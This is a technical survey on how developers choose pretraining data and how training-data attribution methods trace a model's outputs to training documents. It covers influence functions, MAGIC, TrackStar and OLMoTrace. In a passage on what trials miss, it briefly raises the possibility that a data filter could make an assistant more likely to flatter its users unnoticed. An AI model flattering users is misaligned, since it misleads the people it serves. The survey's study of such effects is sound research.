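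Narrower labels do not always give clear answers either. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the 30 percent of the corpus that consisted of material for 27 specific tasks. Performance on only 14 of the tasks changed detectably with the amount of their own material. The task families that were easiest to teach were not the ones that helped most with code.

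Another approach is to change one property of the documents at a time. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on altered versions of the same code, with the whitespace removed, the comments shuffled or the program rewritten as pseudocode. Similar experiments in pretraining could show which features of code matter, but each altered version would require a new training run.

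Dividing the corpus into more domains also quickly increases the number of constants to fit. The best earlier law in Dai and Zheng's comparison has 595 constants for 17 domains, and would have almost 58,000 for 170. Even with 170 domains, each would still contain billions of tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

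## How do developers choose data without knowing what each document does?

Developers choose data with rules of thumb, automatic classifiers and many small training runs. The Olmo 3 report documents the whole process for one corpus, in enough detail that readers can tell which choices Ettinger and colleagues tested and which they adopted without testing.

### From crawled pages to a corpus

About three-quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team started with everything in 104 snapshots of the archive and discarded most of it:

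| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Crawled pages | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Used in training | 3.15 billion |

A program first extracts the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules then discard pages that come from known spam or adult sites, are too short or too long, are full of symbols or repetition, or are not in English. Ettinger's team took most of these rules from DCLM, an earlier open corpus whose developers had compared filters by training models on the data each one kept. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes similar tests for another corpus and acknowledges that most of them were small. The team knows exactly how many pages its rules removed, but it assumes that rules that helped small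 models on an earlier corpus also help larger models on a new one.

Removing duplicates also makes training more efficient, according to earlier work. However, pages with many copies tend to be slightly better than average, so deleting the copies discards some information about quality. The team accepted this loss and later repeated the pages that its own classifier rated highly.

### What a quality classifier rewards

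To build a quality classifier, a developer collects some good examples and a sample of ordinary web text, and trains a simple program to tell them apart. The program then scores every page in the crawl, and the developer keeps those with the highest scores. For Olmo 3, the good examples were explanations from a Reddit forum, synthetic instructions with answers, and conversations with chatbots. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the FineWeb-Edu classifier as giving pages 0 to 5 points for academic topics and polished writing. Developers choose the good examples mostly by judgement. *MiniCPM4* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that texts which improve a model in training also make good examples for a classifier.

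Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a score means. An ideal classifier gives page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of the page among the good examples and p_web(x) its probability in ordinary web text. Suppose that worked arithmetic problems make up 4 in every 1,000 good examples and 1 in every 1,000 web pages, while encyclopedia-style articles make up 50 in every 1,000 of both. The arithmetic scores 0.8 and the articles only 0.5, although the articles are much more typical of the good examples. A page can score well largely because it is unlike ordinary web text.

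The same team trained models with 350 million parameters on more and more strictly filtered text. With most sets of good examples, stricter filtering raised the score on ARC-Easy, a test of science questions. But the loss on the good examples usually fell at first and then rose, and with two of the sets, the strictest filtering gave a higher loss on them than no filtering at all. When the team divided one set into ten parts by the filter's score, strict filtering lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. Filtering therefore improved the test scores, but the usual explanation, that it selects text resembling the good examples, was wrong.

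### Searching for a mixture

Ettinger and colleagues sorted the remaining web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To decide how much of each topic to use, they trained many models with only 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix of topics, and measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to test questions. They fitted a formula for each task, much like the mixture laws described earlier, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average across tasks. They did not let the search repeat any domain more than about four to seven times.

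The resulting corpus uses its mathematical web pages about four and a half times and leaves out about a third of the available text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. In a test on models with a billion parameters, the chosen proportions of web topics, compared with the natural proportions, lowered the loss on correct answers by 0.056 bits per byte on average, though the loss rose slightly on 13 of the 54 tasks.

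The final models are more than 200 and 1,000 times larger than the ones used in the search. Chen and colleagues point out that such methods assume the ranking of mixtures stays much the same as models grow. Ettinger's team also searched for the best topic proportions on DCLM's pages, because its own pages were not ready, and expected the result to carry over. The result did not carry over to midtraining, where the same proportions worked no better than the natural ones.

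For midtraining, the team typically tested each new dataset by training on 5 billion tokens of it and 5 billion tokens of web text, and comparing the result with a run on web text alone. It tried 25 sources of mathematics in 80 short runs and kept five. It then tested the promising sources together, in five rounds of runs as long as the real midtraining. These longer runs require fewer assumptions, but the team still had to decide how to weigh mathematics against general knowledge. A mix without question-and-answer or instruction data scored 60.8 on mathematics and 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology, while the final mix scored 57.3 and 77.4.

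### How often small trials pick the better corpus

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how reliable small trials are. They trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each of the 300 pairs of corpora, they checked whether the corpus that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

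Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for a larger model in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The small models used roughly 2 percent of the larger model's compute. Many of the 60 or so errors probably involved corpora of nearly equal value, since repeated runs on the same corpus could differ by about 2 points on a single benchmark. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute, although only extrapolation can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow.

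Reliability also depended on the benchmark. Tiny models were enough to rank corpora for ARC-Easy, but even much larger ones gave poor predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On two programming tests, the small models solved too few problems for their scores to be useful, but the probability they gave to the correct answer predicted the better corpus about 80 percent of the time. Using this probability did not work for two mathematics tests.

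The results of small trials can also depend on settings unrelated to the data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a model with 125 million parameters to compare DCLM with a version with more duplicates removed. DCLM did better at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. Developers tune the learning rate of a full-sized model to suit its corpus, so a trial at one fixed rate can favour the wrong corpus. When the trials used a much lower rate, the small model ranked 23 datasets almost exactly as carefully tuned models with a billion parameters did. Wang, Wu and colleagues say that data teams at frontier companies routinely rely on small trials, but neither study shows how well the rankings hold for models hundreds of times larger.

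### Twelvefold gains from data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimated how much public corpora have improved. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public corpus and a published model recipe (the network design and training method). They trained models on combinations of these recipes and corpora and compared them on the ten benchmarks used in *DataDecide*. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent of each other.

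At the Chinchilla ratio, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters. Frontier pretraining runs use roughly 50 million times as many, and Patel and Han give several reasons why their result may not hold at that scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from carefully chosen text, while large models may be able to learn from poor text without much harm. Frontier models also train on so many tokens that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Finally, better model recipes may have helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because they prevent failures that don't occur in small runs.

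The benchmarks may also overstate how much better the newer corpora are. Developers chose the filters for some of these corpora based on how much each filter improved scores on similar tests, so part of the twelvefold gain may reflect a closer match to the tests.

### Good-looking text and useful text

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) tested whether text that resembles a respected source is more useful for training. They used two standard methods to pick web pages similar to a mix of Wikipedia, books and pages recommended on Reddit. On average over 15 benchmarks, neither method beat picking pages at random. A third method, which estimates how individual pages affect a model's performance on chosen tasks, matched random selection with half the training compute.

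Some of the pages that the third method chose for a reading test look worthless. One is an advertisement for leather sofas, and another is a dictionary entry followed by one sentence repeated many times with a single word changed. The advertisement contains a question for the reader, which may be why it helped a model learn to answer questions.

"Quality" in this sense depends on what a developer wants the model to do, so these results do not show that quality classifiers fail in general. Engstrom and colleagues used mostly formal prose as their reference, while the classifiers for DCLM and Olmo 3 favour explanations and answers, which are closer to what benchmarks test. In Nait Saada's experiments, the reference set that raised ARC-Easy scores the most was ARC-Easy itself.

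### Filtering or repeating

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The strictest kept 2.1 percent, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text for as many passes as were useful. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions continued to give a lower loss than the unfiltered text. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five.

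When the team added extra web pages with the words in random order, small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better in most cases. A shuffled page about France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a large enough model can learn that the two are connected.

The more text there is, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, unfiltered text pulled ahead after about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. For a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would overtake a moderately filtered version at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times the compute of current frontier runs. The prediction extrapolates to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the true figure could be very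 different. For now, developers have good reason to filter.

With less compute, repeating good text can be the better choice. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) cites experiments in which up to ten passes over strictly filtered text beat a single pass over an unfiltered collection ten times as large. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that fresh unfiltered text beat repeated, strictly filtered text, but concludes that a moderate filter is probably better than either. It also finds that repetition is more harmful to mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V4, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mohri's team did not test such models.

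### Rephrased and synthetic text

Developers can also get more training text by having a model rewrite existing text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which covers more than 1,000 trained models, finds that a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text can reach the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone, while rephrased text alone is no faster. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports gains at every share of synthetic text from 10 to 90 percent, with the best results between 60 and 80 percent. It measured benchmark scores instead of loss, which may explain why the best share was larger. In that study, the rewriting instructions mattered most, and lesson-like formats worked better than plain paraphrases. Using a rewriting model with more than a billion parameters usually brought little extra benefit.

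In the larger of two settings in *Recycling the Web* (2025), adding rewritten pages raised the MMLU score from 42.6 to 49.9, while doubling the supply of web text raised it only to 47.2. But not every kind of rewriting helps. Ettinger and colleagues tested five kinds of synthetic text from one collection and kept only the question-and-answer text, because the other four did worse than natural text.

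### The case for trial and error

Developers have managed well without a deeper account of what each document does, which is the best argument that they don't need one. If Patel and Han are roughly right, better corpora cut the compute needed for a given score twelvefold in six years, at least for small models, even though nobody could say what most documents contributed. Farmers likewise improved their crops for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. A developer mainly needs to know which of two corpora gives the better model, and can find out by running a trial. If the trial leads the developer to choose the wrong one of two nearly equal corpora, the model will be only slightly worse.

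AI systems can now run many of these trials. Patel and Han cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who observed that much of the past progress in data looks like something automated researchers could achieve by testing one change after another. *AutoData* (2026) describes AI agents that write, run and refine programs that select training data. The system in *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) develops a separate cleaning strategy for each category of text, and its refined strategies beat weaker ones by 2.93 points.

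In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), ordinary coding agents matched strong published methods within ten attempts, though they mostly adjusted one approach instead of exploring new ones. When the researchers required each attempt to build on a published method, an agent found a combination that beat strong published methods with a tenth of the data. The experiment involved fine-tuning a model on images and text, so it is only indirect evidence about pretraining.

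### What trials miss

A trial reveals only the effects that someone measures. Olmo 3's development benchmarks cover knowledge, reading, mathematics and code. A data filter could make the finished assistant more likely to flatter its users without changing any of those scores.

Developers can also mistake a side effect of filtering for an improvement in the model. *Gaperon* (2025) hid benchmark questions in a large web corpus and found that the classifiers that made training most efficient also tended to rank those questions highest. Keeping only the top 5 percent of pages ranked by DCLM's classifier can make a model about 20 times as likely to be trained on a leaked question. The test score would then rise, and the developer would count the filter as a success.

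Matlin and colleagues therefore want developers to check how every change of data affects related abilities, safety and general language modelling. They add that a successful trial does not show that the same change would work elsewhere.

Other effects appear only in larger models. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that synthetic text reduced the loss of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by at least 0.06 more than that of a model with 300 million, and that rephrasing starts to help only at a sufficient scale. Qin and colleagues, who used a small rewriting model, had found that paraphrases became less useful than repetition as models grew, so even the direction of the trend may depend on how developers produce the text. In Mohri's experiments, a trial on a model with 15 million parameters would have favoured most of the filters however long it ran,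 although larger models eventually did better without them. Automation makes small trials easier to run, but they can all lead to the same wrong choice. To avoid this, a developer has to run larger trials or understand why the data help well enough to predict which results will change with scale.

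## How can a behaviour be traced to training documents?

Trials compare whole corpora, whereas training data attribution starts with something a finished model does and scores individual training documents by how much they contributed to it. Researchers call the output or test text under study the query. For the pencil problem, the query is the sentence containing "28", and the quantity to explain is the model's penalty for that token.

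### The ideal test

The most direct test is to remove one document from the corpus, retrain the model and compare the results. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the leave-one-out score as the measurement without the document minus the measurement with it. If the penalty for "28" is 0.50 when the corpus includes a certain page of word problems and 0.53 when it doesn't, the page's score is 0.03.

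Nobody can do this for every document. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data of one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, a predecessor of Olmo 3, contain about 3.2 billion documents. Scoring every document would therefore take about 3.2 billion training runs.

Even then, the scores could mislead. If a skill has more examples than it needs, as in the case described earlier, each example would score zero. Shapley values deal with this by averaging a document's effect over every possible selection of the other documents. But this takes 2ⁿ training runs for n documents, which is infeasible even for tiny datasets (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *Bergson*).

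Randomness in training also makes tracing difficult. Two training runs on identical data produce different models if they start from different random parameters or use the data in a different order, and this difference can easily exceed the effect of one document. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes a document's average effect over many runs from its effect on one model, with every random choice held fixed.

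The answer also depends on which change to the training data a researcher has in mind. Matlin and colleagues distinguish between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and replacing the whole data mixture, and warn that an estimate for one change does not apply to the others.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation for language models. It has three steps:

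1. Change the weight of one document. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over N documents. Suppose it minimises J(θ) + ε · L(z, θ) instead, where L(z, θ) is the loss on document z. A small positive ε makes the document count for more. With ε = −1/N, the new term cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.
2. Find out how the best parameters move. At a minimum every slope is zero, so ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, where ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of slopes for all the parameters. If ε changes, θ has to change too, or the equation no longer holds. Differentiating it at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ). H is the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss.
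3. Find out how the query changes. If f is the penalty on the query, the chain rule gives df/dε = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). Multiplying by −1/N gives the predicted effect of removing the document:

Change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The score is thus the product of the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the document's gradient. Ignoring the Hessian, the product is positive if the document and the query push the parameters in the same direction. Removing such a document would raise the penalty on the query.

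The Hessian determines how far a push from one document moves the lowest point of the loss. With a single parameter, it is the curvature, the rate at which the slope of the loss changes. The same push moves the lowest point less in a narrow, steep valley, where the slope changes quickly, than in a wide, flat one. Dividing the push by the curvature accounts for this difference. With many parameters, the Hessian is a table with an entry for every pair of them, and dividing means multiplying by the table's inverse.

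### A case small enough to check

Suppose the whole training set is the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model has a single parameter θ, its estimate of a typical number. The loss on a number x is (x − θ)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so training gives θ = 3.

To predict the effect of removing the 6, the formula uses the slope of the loss on 6, which is −2 · (6 − 3) = −6, and the curvature of the average loss, which is 2. The predicted change is (1/3) · (1/2) · (−6) = −1, which would move the estimate from 3 to 2. The actual mean of the remaining numbers is 1.5.

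| Number removed | Predicted estimate | True estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 |

The formula predicts the right direction for every movement and ranks the three numbers correctly by importance, but each predicted movement is only two-thirds of the true one. The formula assumes that the curvature stays the same, whereas removing one of three numbers also removes a third of the curvature. With 1,000 numbers, the error from removing one would be 0.1 percent. Removing a large group makes the error grow again. If half the numbers are removed, the formula predicts only half of the true movement.

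Predicting the loss on a query adds a second error. If the query is a new number, 4, its loss is 1 when the estimate is 3. The full formula multiplies the predicted movement of −1 by the query's slope, −2, which gives a predicted rise in loss of 2. The actual rise is 5.25, because the estimate moves further than predicted and the query's slope gets steeper as the estimate moves.

### What changes in a neural network

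The derivation assumes that there is one best set of parameters and that training has reached it. But a large network has many sets that fit the data about equally well, and developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and in either case the formula no longer applies.

Researchers usually fix this by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation whose curvature is never negative, and adding a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. In the example with three numbers, a damping of 0.5 would turn the curvature of 2 into 2.5 and shrink the predicted movement from −1 to −0.8. Grosse and colleagues note that the corrected formula estimates how the model would change if the document counted for more while a penalty kept the model's parameters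 and outputs close to their present values, and that it no longer estimates the effect of retraining.

The Hessian's size is a separate obstacle. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have about 49 billion billion entries. Most of the methods below differ mainly in how they avoid calculating it.

A single penalty can serve as the query for a fact or an arithmetic sum, but not for a tendency to flatter users, which can show up in many different sentences. Quirke and colleagues describe a method for such tendencies. A researcher samples several answers to the same prompt, has another model score each one for the behaviour, and combines the scores with the answers' probabilities into one quantity, as in reinforcement learning. This quantity can serve as the query because it has a gradient.

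### Approximating the curvature

The solution that takes the least computation is to leave the Hessian out and compare the two gradients directly, a method known as gradient similarity. Leaving it out can change how the documents rank. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the query's gradient is 1 for both. Document A has a gradient of 10 for the first parameter and 0 for the second, and document B has 0 and 2. Gradient similarity gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 2. Dividing by the curvature lowers A's score to 0.1 and leaves B's at 2, because a parameter with high curvature moves less in response to the same gradient.

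**EK-FAC** uses a simplified Hessian that ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the slope for each weight is the product of a number that enters the layer and a slope at the layer's output, and EK-FAC assumes that these two factors vary independently. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the assumption replaces a trillion Hessian entries with two tables of a million entries each. The tables define a million directions in which the weights can move, and EK-FAC corrects some of the error by remeasuring the curvature along each one. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model they had been applied to before had 300 million.

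The team also saved computation by multiplying the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian once, then comparing the result with each document's gradient. It still had to compute the document gradients, but it used each one for dozens of queries at a time. In some cases it searched only documents that shared distinctive words with the query, which risks missing influential documents that use other words. The team searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus, and it left out the attention layers, using only the layers that process each token separately.

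**TrackStar** can search a whole corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its corpus, over 160 billion tokens in total. They processed each passage's gradient in several steps:

1. Divide the slope for each parameter by its typical size, so that a few parameters with very large slopes do not dominate.
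2. Compress the billions of slopes to 65,536 numbers with random projection, in which each new number is a random mixture of the old ones. Gradients that were similar before the compression remain roughly similar after it.
3. Correct the compressed gradient for curvature, and play down the components that all queries of the same format have in common. Otherwise, passages that merely resemble the question template would rank highly for every query.
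4. Scale the result to a length of one, so that unusual passages with huge gradients do not top every list.

The score is the product of the query's and the passage's processed gradients. The last step makes this score measure how well the gradients' directions agree instead of how much the answer would change.

At two bytes per number, the compressed gradients take up about 48 terabytes, roughly 120,000 times less than the full ones. Their main advantage is that researchers can compute them once and reuse them for every later query. Grosse's team, using EK-FAC, had to recompute the document gradients for each batch of queries.

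### Learning the effects from many training runs

Datamodels use no gradients at all. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of a set of 50,000 pictures, and recorded how confidently each one classified a given test picture. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the result from which training pictures were present:

Predicted result = w₀ + Σ wᵢ · (1 if picture i was in the training set, otherwise 0)

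The fitted weight wᵢ is the score of picture i. The procedure pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that each prediction depends on relatively few pictures. Predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the true average results.

The method was practical because each classifier took only 17 seconds to train, whereas pretraining a large language model once takes weeks. Even at 17 seconds each, training 300,000 classifiers would take about two months on a single processor, and the team trained another 1.5 million, each on a random tenth of the data.

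*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is designed to reach similar accuracy with a handful of trained models. It treats the network as if it were linear near its final parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression, a simple statistical model that has long had a good formula for estimating the effect of leaving out one example. The method compresses the gradients with random projection and averages the scores over several models. On small image and text classifiers, TRAK matched datamodels with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. In Chang and colleagues' tests, however, it found the right sentence fairly often among 300 candidates but almost never among 19.6 million.

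The data selection method of Engstrom and colleagues, which picked out the sofa advertisement, belongs to the same family. Nearly all of these methods also treat the effect of a group of documents as the sum of their individual scores. That assumption fails when documents can substitute for each other, such as surplus examples of the same skill.

### Following the training path

An influence function uses only the finished model, so it cannot account for when a document appeared in training. The three numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose training starts from an estimate of 0 and moves halfway towards each number in turn. With only 1 and then 2, the estimate ends at 1.25. In the order 6, 1, 2, it goes to 3, then 2, and stays at 2, so the 6 raises the result by 0.75. In the order 1, 2, 6, it ends at 3.625, so the 6 raises the result by 2.375.

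Unrolled differentiation calculates such effects without a second training run by following the change that a document caused at its own step through every later step. In the first order, the 6 moves the estimate by 3, and each of the two later steps halves the difference, which leaves 0.75. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that this method works even if training has not reached a minimum. It can also handle several training stages, such as pretraining followed by post-training. But in a real network, each step depends on the parameters at that moment, so the calculation needs the whole history of the run.

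**MAGIC** carries out the full calculation. It works backwards from the query's penalty through every training step, reloading or recomputing the model's state as it goes. The technique comes from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom used MAGIC to predict the losses of a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned without a random 1 percent of the instruction data. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true losses, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions got worse as the researchers removed more data, as in the example with three numbers.

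Tracing this accurately takes three to five times as much compute per query as training the model. If that held for pretraining, tracing a single answer of the larger Olmo 3 would occupy its developers' machines for about five to eight months. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a document's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. A simple fix is to begin the tracing after a few hundred training steps, but then the earliest documents get no score.

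In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to trace many queries. One backward pass can trace a weighted sum of queries as easily as a single query, so they trace a few well-chosen sums and estimate each query's scores from them. They designed one method, MAGE, to recover the scores themselves, with priority for queries with large influences, and another, SPELL, to predict the results of retraining, with equal weight for every query. The largest language model they tested had 92 million parameters.

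**SOURCE**, a compromise developed by Bae and colleagues, divides training into a few segments and assumes that gradients and curvature stay about the same within each. It then does something close to an influence calculation for each segment, and needed only six saved checkpoints in their experiments.

Quirke and colleagues compared four of the methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on altered training sets, predicted each result by adding up a method's document scores, and measured how well the predicted order of the results matched the true order. This measure, the linear datamodeling score, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. MAGIC scored 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. Methods that followed more of the training path did better, although TrackStar's heavy compression probably also lowered its score. The comparison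 covers only fine-tuning of a small model, and nobody can retrain a large one hundreds of times to repeat it for pretraining.

### Which words in a document count

All the gradient methods have to combine the scores of single tokens into one score for a document. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that this step loses a lot of information. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as what a made-up function returns, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. The evidence was usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document diluted it.

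The usual loss, −log p, makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the key token a probability of 0.99, that token's gradient shrinks to a hundredth, while badly predicted filler words keep most of theirs. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(p/(1 − p)), whose gradient lacks this factor, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one case, changing the loss alone moved a correct document from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. With both changes, the share of correct documents that several methods found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

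### Training on the output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train the model on the output and observe which documents it then predicts differently. This reverses the procedure of measuring how a document changed the output. It relies on the hypothesis that influence is about equally strong in both directions. The influence formula gives some support for this, because swapping the document and the query leaves the product unchanged if both are measured by their loss.

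A method called DABGO makes two copies of the model. It trains one copy for ten small steps to make the output being traced more probable, and the other for ten to make it less probable. It then calculates the loss of both copies on every training passage and ranks the passages by how much the two losses differ. The ranking ignores which loss is higher, so it doesn't separate passages that encouraged the output from passages that discouraged it.

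The method requires no document gradients, but each query takes two passes over the corpus. By the operation counts given earlier, that is about two-thirds of the computation needed to train on the corpus once. The team tested DABGO on GPT-2-style models trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and 2 million tokens of literature. For four outputs in the style of literary authors, the team also removed the top-ranked passages and retrained. The loss on those outputs rose more than when the team removed passages chosen by TrackStar or by text search. This is only a first indication, because the retraining test covered four outputs from a very small model.

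| Method | Main assumption | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Curvature is the same in every direction | Final model | One gradient per document |
| EK-FAC | Layers do not interact; training is near a minimum | Final model, two small tables and a list of curvatures per layer | One gradient per document for each batch of queries |
| TrackStar | Compression preserves similarity | Final model, a compressed gradient for every document | One gradient per document, reused for later queries |
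| Datamodels | Effects of documents add up | Results of many retrained models | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs or more |
| TRAK | The network is nearly linear around its final parameters | Several models and their compressed gradients | One gradient per document and model |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature are steady within each segment | A few checkpoints | One influence calculation per segment |
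| MAGIC | Training is smooth and every random choice is fixed | A repeatable training run | Three to five training runs per query |
| DABGO | Influence is equal in both directions | Final model and two altered copies | Two passes over the corpus per query |

The best method depends heavily on the number of queries. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC was 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and EK-FAC for a single test picture, but MAGIC needs more computation with every further query, while the computation for the other two stays almost constant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) left out MAGIC and SOURCE for this reason in *Under the Influence*, which evaluated influence functions on many queries.

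### Searching for matching text

Text search takes much less compute, but it finds documents that resemble an output, whether or not they had any effect on the model. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls sources that support a statement corroborative and sources that shaped the model contributive. All the methods described so far are meant to find contributive sources.

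The search engine infini-gram makes exact search practical for very large corpora. It stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so a program can look up a phrase of any length like a word in a dictionary. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) describes indexes covering 5 trillion tokens and a more compact version, infini-gram mini, that covers 83 terabytes of text.

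OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to link a model's answers to its training data. It finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the ones with the rarest words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents higher when they contain the query's words, especially rare ones. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens for matches to an answer of about 450 tokens takes around 4.5 seconds on a machine without graphics processors.

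In one example, an OLMo model solved a competition problem and, as one step, calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. OLMoTrace found the same line of working in the post-training data. The model could have copied that line, but it could also have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer.

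For the pencil problem, a search might find a page with the words "3 boxes of 12 pencils" and miss one about crates of eggs that did more to teach the model multiplication. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse than another method on snippets longer than 15, because every new name interrupts the match.

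BM25 beats many gradient methods at finding documents that state a fact. It did well in Yu and colleagues' tests, which used invented names that were easy to match. Chang and colleagues also found it better than TrackStar at locating passages that contain the relevant fact. However, training the model for one more step on TrackStar's passages changed its answer more. A good text match is therefore weak evidence that a document influenced the model. But text search can show whether a fact or a test question was in the corpus at all, which gradient scores cannot.

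### Who can trace a model

Text search requires the corpus, and gradient methods require the model's parameters as well. SOURCE also needs intermediate checkpoints, and MAGIC needs a training run that it can replay exactly. Quirke and colleagues note that the developers of Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters of their models. Outside researchers can therefore use SOURCE and MAGIC on these models only to study fine-tuning they do themselves.

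Frontier developers publish neither their corpora nor their checkpoints. They can trace the behaviour of their own models, as Anthropic did in 2023, but outsiders cannot repeat the work. Most independent studies therefore use Pythia or OLMo, whose developers released the models with their training corpora and many checkpoints. Other researchers train their own small models. Sindlinger and colleagues trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and still scored only a sample of about five million sentences because scoring everything would have taken too much computation.

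A developer could let outsiders trace a model's behaviour without releasing the training data. The Allen Institute offers OLMoTrace on a public website, and the same system would work for any model whose provider has the full training data. But it would also make copyrighted or private text in the corpus easier to find, which gives companies a reason not to offer it. Causal tracing would be much harder for a model like DeepSeek-V4, whose corpus is about 200 times as large as the one Chang's team searched. A store of compressed gradients like TrackStar's would take up roughly 10 petabytes for that corpus.

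## What has tracing found about facts, reasoning and other behaviours?

Tracing studies suggest that a model's answer to a factual question depends mostly on documents specific to that question, whereas its solution to an arithmetic problem depends on documents that also help with many other such problems. Few studies address this, and only one searched a whole training corpus.

### From shared words to shared themes

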